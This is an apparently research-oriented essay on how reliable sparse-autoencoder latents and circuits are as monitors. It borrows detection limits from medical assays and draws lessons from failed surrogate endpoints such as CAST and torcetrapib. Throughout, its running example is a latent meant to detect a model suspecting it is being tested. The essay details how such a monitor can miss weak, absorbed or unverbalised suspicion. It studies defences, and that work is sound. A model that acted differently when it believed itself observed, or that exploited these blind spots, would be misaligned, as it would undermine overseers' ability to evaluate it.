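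One response is to report only the parts of a circuit that are found consistently. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if its probability of selection across many random subsets of the data passes a threshold, and makes no claim about borderline cases. The resulting circuits for image classifiers overlapped closely across 40 random seeds. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies a similar rule to attribution graphs, keeping only the edges that survive every pruning setting. Both procedures select for stability, so a researcher still has to check that the remaining components or edges account for the behaviour.

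The result also depends on the unit of comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from an ordinary network and one trained with most of its weights at zero. The overlap was low for groups of connections and much higher for attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and breaking the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule sharply reduced the overlap between heads. An overlap threshold of 0.8 therefore means little unless the researcher also states which units she is comparing and how she breaks ties.

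The three tasks Méloux and colleagues used all have short prompts and a clear right answer. Nobody knows how much discovered circuits would overlap for a behaviour such as acting differently when a prompt seems to be a test, where the prompts are long and the relevant cues vary.

How much overlap a laboratory needs also depends on what it will do with the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of SAE latents to build steering vectors for Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers resampled the examples, the edges overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 and changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. These circuits would fail the 0.8 threshold but still be good enough for steering, though two resamples are a small test.

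A claim that one attention head carries the model's suspicion into its answer needs different evidence. The laboratory could report how often that head's edges appear across both resamples and reasonable changes of method. Average overlap is not enough to judge the claim, because it could be 0.85 even if those edges kept changing, or 0.5 even if they appeared every time.

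## Detection limits for rare concepts and behaviours

Every instrument has a detection limit, an amount below which it cannot reliably detect what it measures. This limit matters most for the release decision, where low readings from the suspicion latent are reassuring. Medical laboratories have a standard procedure for finding an assay's detection limit, and researchers can apply most of it to a latent.

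### How a laboratory finds its limits

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes guidelines for medical testing, sets out the procedure in *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures*, usually called EP17. Akinaga, Takahashi and colleagues applied it to an assay for a molecule in the cell walls of tuberculosis bacteria (*Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool*, 2024).

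They began with blanks, samples of sputum that contained none of the molecule. The 120 blank readings had a mean of 1.35 picograms per millilitre and a standard deviation (SD) of 1.02. The limit of blank (LoB) is the highest reading a blank is likely to give:

$$\text{LoB} = \text{mean}_{\text{blank}} + 1.645\,\text{SD}_{\text{blank}} = 1.35 + 1.645 \times 1.02 \approx 3.03$$

In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so about one blank in 20 will still exceed this limit. Akinaga and colleagues then added small amounts of the molecule to clean sputum and took another 120 readings, which had a standard deviation of 2.21. The limit of detection (LoD) is

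$$\text{LoD} = \text{LoB} + 1.645\,\text{SD}_{\text{low}} = 3.03 + 1.645 \times 2.21 \approx 6.67.$$

A sample with 6.67 picograms per millilitre should give a reading above the limit of blank about 95% of the time. The limit of quantification is the smallest amount that the assay can measure with a stated accuracy, which is harder than detecting it. Akinaga and colleagues put this limit at 7.44 picograms per millilitre, where repeated readings vary by 20% of their average.

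Suppose a researcher does the same for a latent and finds a blank mean of 0.10, a blank standard deviation of 0.04, and a standard deviation of 0.06 on transcripts with only a faint hint of suspicion. Then

$$\text{LoB} = 0.10 + 1.645 \times 0.04 \approx 0.166, \qquad \text{LoD} = 0.166 + 1.645 \times 0.06 \approx 0.265.$$

The tuberculosis limit is a concentration, but 0.265 is an activation reading, so she would have to describe the weakest detectable case in words, such as a transcript with one faint cue. She could also find the reading at which rewording a transcript changes the activation by 20%, but a true limit of quantification would require samples with known amounts of suspicion.

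### Blank prompts and readings of zero

These formulas assume roughly normal readings, but an SAE sets most latents to exactly zero on most text. Suppose the researcher runs 200 blank transcripts, and the latent reads 0 on 180 of them and 2 on the other 20. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so the formula gives a limit of blank of 1.19, which 10% of the blanks exceed instead of the intended 5%.

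EP17 has a ranked version for such data. The researcher sorts her $N$ blank readings and takes the value at position $0.95N + 0.5$. With 200 blanks, that position is halfway between the 190th and 191st readings. Both are 2, so only a reading above 2 counts as a signal.

Yang, Chiu and colleagues used this version for tau, a protein linked to dementia, in *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma* (2017). Most of their 60 blanks read about −0.10, but a few were much higher. Position 57.5 in the ranking fell between readings of 0.00 and 0.02, so the limit of blank was 0.01. The normal formula would have given a limit of about −0.03 for the same readings, and four or five blanks reached that value instead of the intended three.

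If a latent reads zero on more than 95% of blanks, the limit of blank found by ranking those readings is zero, and any activation counts as a signal. The latent may also read zero on many transcripts where suspicion is weak, so the researcher should rank those readings too, as *Analytical validation of an ultrasensitive multiplexed immunoassay for blood-based biomarkers* did for both the limit of blank and the limit of detection. She would look for the faintest cue at which the latent's reading exceeds the limit of blank on at least 95% of transcripts.

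She also has to decide what counts as a blank. Yang and colleagues used a plain salt solution, although they developed the test for blood plasma. *Analytical performances of a glycated albumin assay* describes a blank made from real serum by removing the albumin with a resin. For her, a random web page would be like the salt solution. An alignment-test transcript with every cue that it is a test removed would be closer to real use. The resin removes a known molecule, but she cannot be sure that her editing removes the model's suspicion. If the suspicion remains in some of her blanks, she will set the limit too high and miss weak cases. She also needs many different transcripts, not repeated runs of one.

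A laboratory that uses someone else's dictionary might only check the developer's stated limits. CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation Guide* describes a smaller study for this purpose, with a few samples over a few days. *Validación del reactivo fCAL turbo Buhlmann para la determinación de calprotectina*, a Spanish check of a test for an inflammation marker, accepts the manufacturer's limit of blank if no more than 3 of 20 blank readings exceed it. This rule is lenient, because the manufacturer's claim would still pass about 65% of the time if 15% of blanks exceeded the limit, three times the intended share.

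### Whether the dictionary has a latent for the concept

So far the researcher has had a latent to test, but a dictionary is unlikely to have a separate latent for a concept that occurs below a certain frequency. This frequency is the dictionary's coverage limit. Its reading limit is how clearly a concept must be present before an existing latent responds.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured coverage on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from March 2024. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million. They then checked 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods per category in dictionaries of three sizes. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

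$$\frac{1}{\text{number of working latents}}.$$

Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents worked, so the threshold for that dictionary was a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

The rule is at best a rough guide for something like suspicion of a test. Templeton and colleagues estimated frequency by searching the training text for single words, but no single word marks suspicion. They also note that a search for the element "lead" finds other meanings of the word. A concept without its own latent may still be detectable, because several latents can identify it together. In their example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York state would be enough to specify New York City.

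Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn rare concepts slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that if a feature is active on a fraction $\rho$ of examples, the average update to its direction is proportional to $\rho$. In SynthSAEBench, artificial features appear in 0.05% to 40% of samples, so with plain gradient descent the rarest would take at least 800 times as long as the most common to learn equally well. In a simplified analysis of Adam, which is used to train many SAEs, the ratio is at least the square root of 800, or about 28.

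Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, divides the frequency out of the update. They tested it with 16,384 latents for 16,384 artificial features, so a shortage of latents could not explain any missed features. BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any other design they tried, but it needs more computation per example.

Those features are still common by the standards of a safety problem. In the 200 million samples that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to train an SAE, a feature with a frequency of 0.05% appears about 100,000 times, while one with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would appear 2,000 times. BeFOND also improved concept detection on Gemma 2 2B, but Vafaii and colleagues averaged the results over 113 tasks without sorting the concepts by rarity, so it is unclear how far the method lowers the coverage limit for a language model.

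### Dictionaries for a narrow domain

A laboratory can also make a rare concept more common by changing the training text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions, roughly 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance in activations than Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models. They also had latents for specific subjects such as infectious mononucleosis, while the general latents listed for comparison included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an".

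O'Neill and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on general text had no latents for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data did. An SAE trained mostly on web pages could similarly lack latents for a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

Suppose suspicion appears once in 100 million tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of alignment-test transcripts. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary trained on the transcripts would need about 100,000 working latents instead of 100 million. This is only an extrapolation. O'Neill and colleagues' evidence is mainly reconstruction and label scores, and they do not report how often a latent for a disease responds when a patient's notes describe it.

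Narrow training usually has less text to draw on, which tends to make individual latents less reproducible. The laboratory would also have to measure the limit of blank again before using the dictionary on other text, such as conversations with real users.

### Whether an existing latent responds

Once a dictionary latent has a convincing label, researchers usually judge the latent by the passages that activate it. This misses cases where the latent should have been active but was not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such cases by giving a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asking for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

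The study used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Flaws in the new passages did not obviously cause these low rates. Human raters judged 62 passages that had failed to activate their latents and found 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate them.

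Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the dictionary's latents, including the rare ones that matter most here, so their 6% share of poor latents describes only the remainder. To be included, a latent needed at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, which rules out most latents that are active less than about once in 130,000 tokens. It also had to respond to shortened versions of its own passages. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so a laboratory that trains a larger dictionary to cover rarer concepts may find that its new or existing latents miss more cases.

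Weak activations raise the opposite problem of false alarms. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of one latent were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the latent's activations are irrelevant to the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples is misleading. A higher cutoff would remove many of the irrelevant passages, but also faint references to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about weak activations because strong ones affect the model's behaviour most. Weak activations matter more for a monitor meant to catch early or partial suspicion.

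Feature absorption can cause a latent to miss a concept even when the concept's signal is strong. A general latent fails to activate because a more specific one also represents the general concept. Suppose a dictionary has latents for mathematics and algebra, with perpendicular directions of length 1. A passage about algebra activates both at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations, is 2. If the algebra latent's direction instead points halfway between the two original directions, that latent alone can produce the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training favours a mathematics latent that does not activate on algebra.

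A general suspicion latent could likewise fail to activate whenever a more specific latent responds to, say, fictional company emails that look staged. Making the emails more obviously staged would not make the general latent activate. Chemists call a similar problem the hook effect, in which a very high concentration gives a lower reading than a moderate one. Yang and colleagues found it in their protein test above 3,000 picograms per millilitre. A laboratory therefore has to test the latent on several kinds of blatant cases as well as faint ones.

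Absorption does not seem to affect rare concepts more than common ones. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty to reduce absorption, compared 26 latents for the first letters of words. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10%, and the rate rose slightly with letter frequency, if it changed at all. But 26 letters are a small sample, and O'Neill and colleagues doubt that first-letter tests are very informative about absorption in a specialised domain. A researcher who finds the specific latents that absorb the concept can count activation of any of them as a signal, although each one adds its own false alarms.

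### Rare cases and false alarms

An assay that works well for patients with symptoms can be nearly useless for screening everyone, because most alarms come from the much larger group of healthy people. Suppose 1 transcript in 100,000 contains real suspicion, and a latent's cutoff catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10 million transcripts, the laboratory would see:

| | Suspicion | No suspicion |
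|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | 95 | 499,995 |
| Below the cutoff | 5 | 9,499,905 |

Only about one alarm in 5,300 would be real. If half of all transcripts contained suspicion, 95% of the same latent's alarms would be real.

EP17's usual limits aim for a 5% rate of both false positives and false negatives, so a latent could meet them and still swamp the reviewers with false alarms. Adding a second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are real to about one in 280, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, which is unlikely for two latents from one dictionary. To make half the alarms real without missing more cases, the laboratory would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1 in 105,000. Choosing a cutoff that strict from the ranked readings would take hundreds of thousands of blank transcripts.

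Those blanks must also be whole transcripts. The suspicion latent's score is its highest activation on any token, so each token is another chance for a false alarm. With a false positive rate of only 1 in 10,000 per token, a transcript of 2,000 tokens would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent:

$$1 - 0.9999^{2000} \approx 0.18$$

In practice false alarms probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would lower the figure.

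The release decision depends on the share of transcripts above the cutoff. With the error rates in the table, that share would be 5.0000% if the model never suspected a test and 5.0009% if it did so once in 100,000 transcripts. No realistic test suite could distinguish the two, so the laboratory should not report a share of 5.0000% as evidence that the model never suspects a test. Whether such rare suspicion matters depends on what the model does when it occurs.

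### What a silent latent shows

A latent labelled as suspicion of a test may be inactive because the model doesn't suspect one. It may also be inactive because the suspicion was too weak to activate it, a more specific latent activated instead, or the label is wrong. To measure how often the latent misses real cases, the researcher needs transcripts in which she knows the model suspected a test.

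Suppose the latent responds to all $n$ of them. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a tool that misses none of 60 known cases probably has a miss rate below 5%, and one that misses none of 300 probably has a miss rate below 1%. One miss in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

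An inactive latent is stronger evidence that a concept is absent when the latent's miss rate is low. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the model suspected a test in a given transcript, and 5% of blanks activate the latent. If the latent misses 5% of real cases and does not activate on this transcript, her estimate should fall to about 0.6%. If it misses half, as some well-labelled latents in Tian and colleagues' study do, her estimate should fall only to 5.5%.

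The rule of three applies only to cases like the ones she tested. If all 300 are transcripts where the model writes that it suspects a test, the result sets no limit on how often the latent misses suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Scenarios where removing the test cues changes the model's behaviour could provide such cases, but the model might have reacted to the cues without suspecting anything.

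Even a latent that never misses cannot detect suspicion that does not occur in the tests. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a suite of 10,000 transcripts has about a 90% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, no alarms in 10,000 transcripts would show only that the rate is likely below about 3 in 10,000. To show that it is likely below 1 in 100,000, the laboratory would need 300,000 transcripts with no alarms.

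Absorption makes a latent's repeated failure to respond weaker evidence of absence than these numbers imply. If the latent never responds to staged company emails, a thousand such transcripts provide no more evidence than one. The researcher can guard against this by testing each kind of cue separately, but that takes more known cases. If she divides 300 of them evenly among ten kinds and the latent responds to all, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10% for each kind, compared with 1% for all 300 together.

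## Surrogate endpoints that misled medicine

An assay with a low detection limit can still lead doctors to the wrong treatment if improving what it measures does not help the patient. Doctors learned this from failures in the qualification of surrogate endpoints, the markers that stand in for patients' outcomes in trials.

A trial that measures survival may need thousands of patients and several years. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that the resources such trials require are a powerful incentive to find designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up. Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician, gave an example in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Some patients carry antibiotic-resistant gut bacteria that can cause dangerous bloodstream infections.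 Testing whether a drug prevents those infections would take more than 1,000 patients, so researchers wanted to test whether it cleared the bacteria from the gut instead.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some patients have ventricular premature beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These often cause no symptoms, but patients who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors presumed that most sudden deaths after a heart attack came from a disturbed heart rhythm, so a drug that removed the extra beats seemed likely to save lives.

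Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed extra heartbeats well. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and some milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney (1989) recounts in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the drugs had also become very popular for suppressing benign extra beats.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) began enrolling patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to find out whether suppressing premature heartbeats prevented deaths. The design, described in NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, required patients to have at least six premature beats an hour on a portable heart monitor and a heart that pumped less strongly than normal. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. Investigators then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if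 their premature beats had fallen by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached this stage, according to the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). Treatment had therefore already worked in all 1,727 as measured by the surrogate, the suppression of premature beats.

In April 1989, the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final count, after an average of ten months, was:

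| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

For every 1,000 patients treated, there were about 48 extra deaths, mostly of the kind doctors had hoped to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that the drug companies' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients had given no sign of the danger. Some people with damaged hearts die whatever they take, so extra deaths are hard to recognise without a placebo group.

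Even with a placebo group, researchers can overlook deaths if they focus on the marker. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a small trial of another antiarrhythmic drug, lorcainide. By the sixth week, 9 of 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Heart recordings that week, which could not include the patients who had died, showed severe arrhythmias in 2 of 24 patients on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmia and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

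Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking encainide or flecainide when the CAST results became public. Maloney reports that the FDA and the companies urged doctors to use the drugs only for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias. The investigators then compared a third drug, moricizine, with placebo, but stopped that trial early too because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that in the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial showed no sign of a benefit to offset the early deaths.

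*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts that CAST justified a warning against flecainide for patients with a past heart attack and a weakened heart. It argues that doctors have since extended the result to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with high levels of HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, tend to have less heart disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 patients either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year, patients taking torcetrapib had 72% more HDL and 25% less LDL, the harmful kind, than when they started.

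The investigators had planned about four and a half years of follow-up but stopped after a median of 550 days. By then, 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had suffered a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the control group, and 1.2% had died, compared with 0.8%. The estimated increase in the risk of death was 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 119%.

Researchers still disagree about why more patients died on torcetrapib. The drug also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. *Obicetrapib*, a review of later drugs of the same type, links the extra deaths to such off-target effects. But blood pressure alone is a poor explanation. In an analysis described in the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose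 least died more often than the rest.

*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that an off-target effect of torcetrapib would have had to cancel the whole benefit expected from better cholesterol levels and then cause further harm. It adds that dalcetrapib, another drug of this type, neither raised blood pressure nor reduced cardiovascular deaths. The dalcetrapib result is the better evidence against HDL as a surrogate because it does not depend on knowing why patients died on torcetrapib.

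### Four ways a surrogate can fail

In 1996 Fleming and David DeMets drew four causal diagrams of surrogate failure. In words, they are:

| Causal structure | Result of relying on the marker |
|---|---|
| The disease affects the marker and the outcome separately | A drug can improve the marker without changing the outcome |
| The disease affects the outcome through the marker and by other paths, and the drug acts only on the path through the marker | The drug looks better than it is |
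| The paths are the same, but the drug acts only on those that bypass the marker | A useful drug looks useless |
| The drug also affects the outcome by a route of its own, independent of the disease | The marker gives no sign of the extra benefit or harm |

Fleming's example of the first is mother-to-child transmission of HIV. Pregnant women with more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are less likely to pass on the virus, but raising their count with a drug late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission. The gut bacteria could illustrate the second, since a drug might clear them from the gut but leave them on the skin.

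Fleming illustrates the third diagram with a trial of gamma-interferon in children with an inherited immune disorder. Researchers had planned to measure how well the children's cells killed bacteria, which would have spared half of the children three placebo injections a week. They later chose to count serious infections as well. Infections fell by 70% while bacterial killing did not change, so if they had relied on the marker alone, they would have rejected a good treatment. Fleming places CAST under the fourth diagram.

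Fleming notes that a marker off the causal path can still help to diagnose a disease or forecast its course.

### Why correlation is not enough

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate must give a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, the treatment should leave $S$ unchanged exactly when it leaves $T$ unchanged:

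$$P(S \mid Z) = P(S) \iff P(T \mid Z) = P(T)$$

In practice, researchers check two conditions:

$$P(T \mid S) \neq P(T), \qquad P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The left-hand condition requires the surrogate to be correlated with the outcome. The right-hand condition requires that, once a patient's surrogate value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. The surrogate then captures the treatment's whole effect.

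Suppose that 2% of untreated patients with few extra heartbeats die, and 6% of those with many. Suppose the rates for treated patients are 8% and 12%. Extra beats still correlate with death in both groups, but the right-hand condition fails because treated patients die more often than untreated patients with the same number of extra beats.

Passing this test does not prove that the treatment works through the surrogate, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that later work found the test does not support causal claims. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable overall, but patients who have few extra heartbeats because of a drug may differ from those who have few without it. Fleming adds that a drug's hidden benefit and hidden harm could cancel out in one trial, so that the surrogate appears to account for the drug's whole effect.

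The most troubling result of relying on surrogate endpoints is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker of good health but makes patients worse. Fleming describes an example from a trial in patients with kidney failure, where the marker was hematocrit, the proportion of blood made up of red cells.

1. Within each treatment group, every 10-point increase in hematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death.
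2. A higher dose of the drug epogen raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points compared with the standard dose.
3. The death rate was 30% higher on the higher dose, although the correlation had predicted a fall of at least 25%.

If the correlation between higher hematocrit and lower mortality had been entirely causal, the drug's other effects would have had to multiply the risk of death by about 1.30/0.75, or 1.7. Fleming suspects that blood clots were partly responsible. Some of the correlation may also have arisen because healthier patients reach a higher hematocrit more easily.

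### Evidence from many trials

A better test uses the results of many randomised trials. For each trial $i$, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $a_i$, and on the true outcome, $b_i$, and fit a line:

$$b_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 a_i + e_i$$

Trial-level association means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. If the two effects are plotted against each other, with one point per trial, the points lie close to a line. Differences in patients' health cannot explain either effect, because randomisation spreads healthier patients evenly between the groups. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* observes that trial-level association is rarer than correlation among individual patients.

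Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has set numerical limits for the correlation $R$ between a treatment's effect on a surrogate and its effect on the clinical outcome. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* explains that the institute considers a surrogate highly reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval for $R$ is at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70. An estimate of 0.90 with an interval from 0.75 to 0.96 meets neither condition, so the surrogate's validity would be uncertain.

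Blood pressure is one of the few surrogates that Fleming regards as validated. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs measured both blood pressure and clinical outcomes, and the fall in pressure accurately predicted the size of the benefit, though he warns that very large reductions do not always help more. Recurrence of colon cancer after surgery was also a reliable surrogate in an analysis of 18 trials, where treatments that delayed or reduced recurrence improved survival in proportion. But Fleming notes that surrogates "tend to work best where you need them the least", and recurrence comes so close to death from the disease that using it saves only modest time.

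HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, was more useful but for a narrower range of patients. In 2011 Fleming thought that keeping it undetectable for a year was probably a reliable sign of fewer AIDS-related illnesses and deaths in patients with very low CD4 counts. He was much less sure that it predicted the long-term health of people with new infections.

Evidence from one class of drugs may not apply to another. Trials of statins had linked large falls in LDL to better survival, and torcetrapib also lowered LDL. Fleming says researchers should ideally validate a surrogate separately for each class.

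### How many surrogates regulators can rely on

The FDA can give a drug regular approval based on a surrogate endpoint that is known to predict benefit. For a serious condition, it can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit, and the company must then run further trials to confirm it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that the agency lists more than 200 surrogates it has accepted or would accept but does not state how strong the evidence is for each.

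A 2024 analysis summarised by Emory University examined 37 of the listed surrogates for chronic diseases. For 22 of them, it found no published meta-analysis of their link with any clinical outcome, and few of the others had strong evidence. Drug companies or the FDA may hold unpublished data, so some of the 22 may be valid even though outsiders have little means of checking them.

More recent studies suggest that later trials often don't settle whether a drug approved on a surrogate endpoint helps patients. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes a 2025 study of 50 accelerated approvals outside cancer. The FDA had converted 19 to regular approval, 10 of them based on surrogates, and in 7 cases the company had used the same endpoint again.

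Cancer drug approvals have come to rely more on weaker surrogates. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of 385 approvals. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share based mainly on overall survival fell from 40% to 18.7%. The share based on response rate, the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink, rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most of the approvals studied were regular ones based on surrogates, so the companies had no duty under the accelerated pathway to confirm the benefit afterwards.

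British evidence is similar. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed selected appraisals of cancer treatments by NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. Of 37 surrogates, 11 had support from randomised trials, 7 from observational studies and 12 from clinical opinion. The remaining 7 had no supporting evidence.

### The tests a proxy must pass

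*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* summarises international drug guidelines, which call for the first three kinds of evidence below. The failures of antiarrhythmic drugs and torcetrapib are good reasons to add the other two.

- **Plausibility:** there is a credible causal route from the proxy to the outcome.
- **Prediction:** the proxy predicts the outcome in individual cases.
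- **Response to treatment:** across many randomised trials, changes in the proxy predict the direction and size of changes in the outcome.
- **Range:** those trials cover the kind of treatment, the patients and the size of change now in question.
- **Other effects:** researchers also measure the outcome directly, so that they can detect harm the proxy does not reflect.

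## Whether quality scores for dictionaries track what they stand for

Interpretability researchers use surrogates too. They want dictionaries that help people understand, monitor or change a model, but testing every new design on a real task would take too long, so they compare designs by proxy metrics, scores that stand in for a quality they cannot observe. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight scores into a test suite and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. Researchers now routinely use the suite to argue that one SAE design is better than another.

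### The scores

| Score | How researchers compute it | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Compare the activations with the SAE's reconstruction | How much information the dictionary keeps |
| Loss recovered | Put the reconstruction into the model and measure how well it still predicts text | Whether the dictionary keeps the information the model uses |
| Sparsity | Count the active latents on an average token | Whether each latent represents a single concept |
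| Automated label score | Have one language model label a latent and another use the label to predict which passages activate it | Whether people can understand the latents |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier on the few latents that best separate texts with and without a known concept | Whether the concept has latents of its own |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender, then delete the latents for the unwanted one | Whether someone can remove one concept and keep another |
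| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the latents for one class, such as a profession, and compare the damage to classifiers for that class and for others | Whether different concepts use different latents |
| RAVEL | Change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, and check that it still gives the language as French | Whether someone can edit one fact precisely |

Some of these scales are less demanding than they look. Loss recovered is

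$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss when researchers set the activations to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 0.95, although the model's loss has risen by a fifth. The label score uses 14 passages per latent, of which 10 are random. A judge that called every passage inactive would be right about 71% of the time.

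Karvonen and colleagues warn against relying on reconstruction and sparsity alone. An infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but this would explain nothing. In their tests, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than some other designs but did best on five of the eight scores. They do not combine the scores into one number because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

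In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin audits the last five scores in the table, along with sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that the suite has since added.

### Noise on a fixed dictionary

Chanin scored one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the random seed. The latents give the same readings each time, but the scoring involves random choices, such as which latents to label, so the scores vary.

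| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
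| TPP, 50 deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

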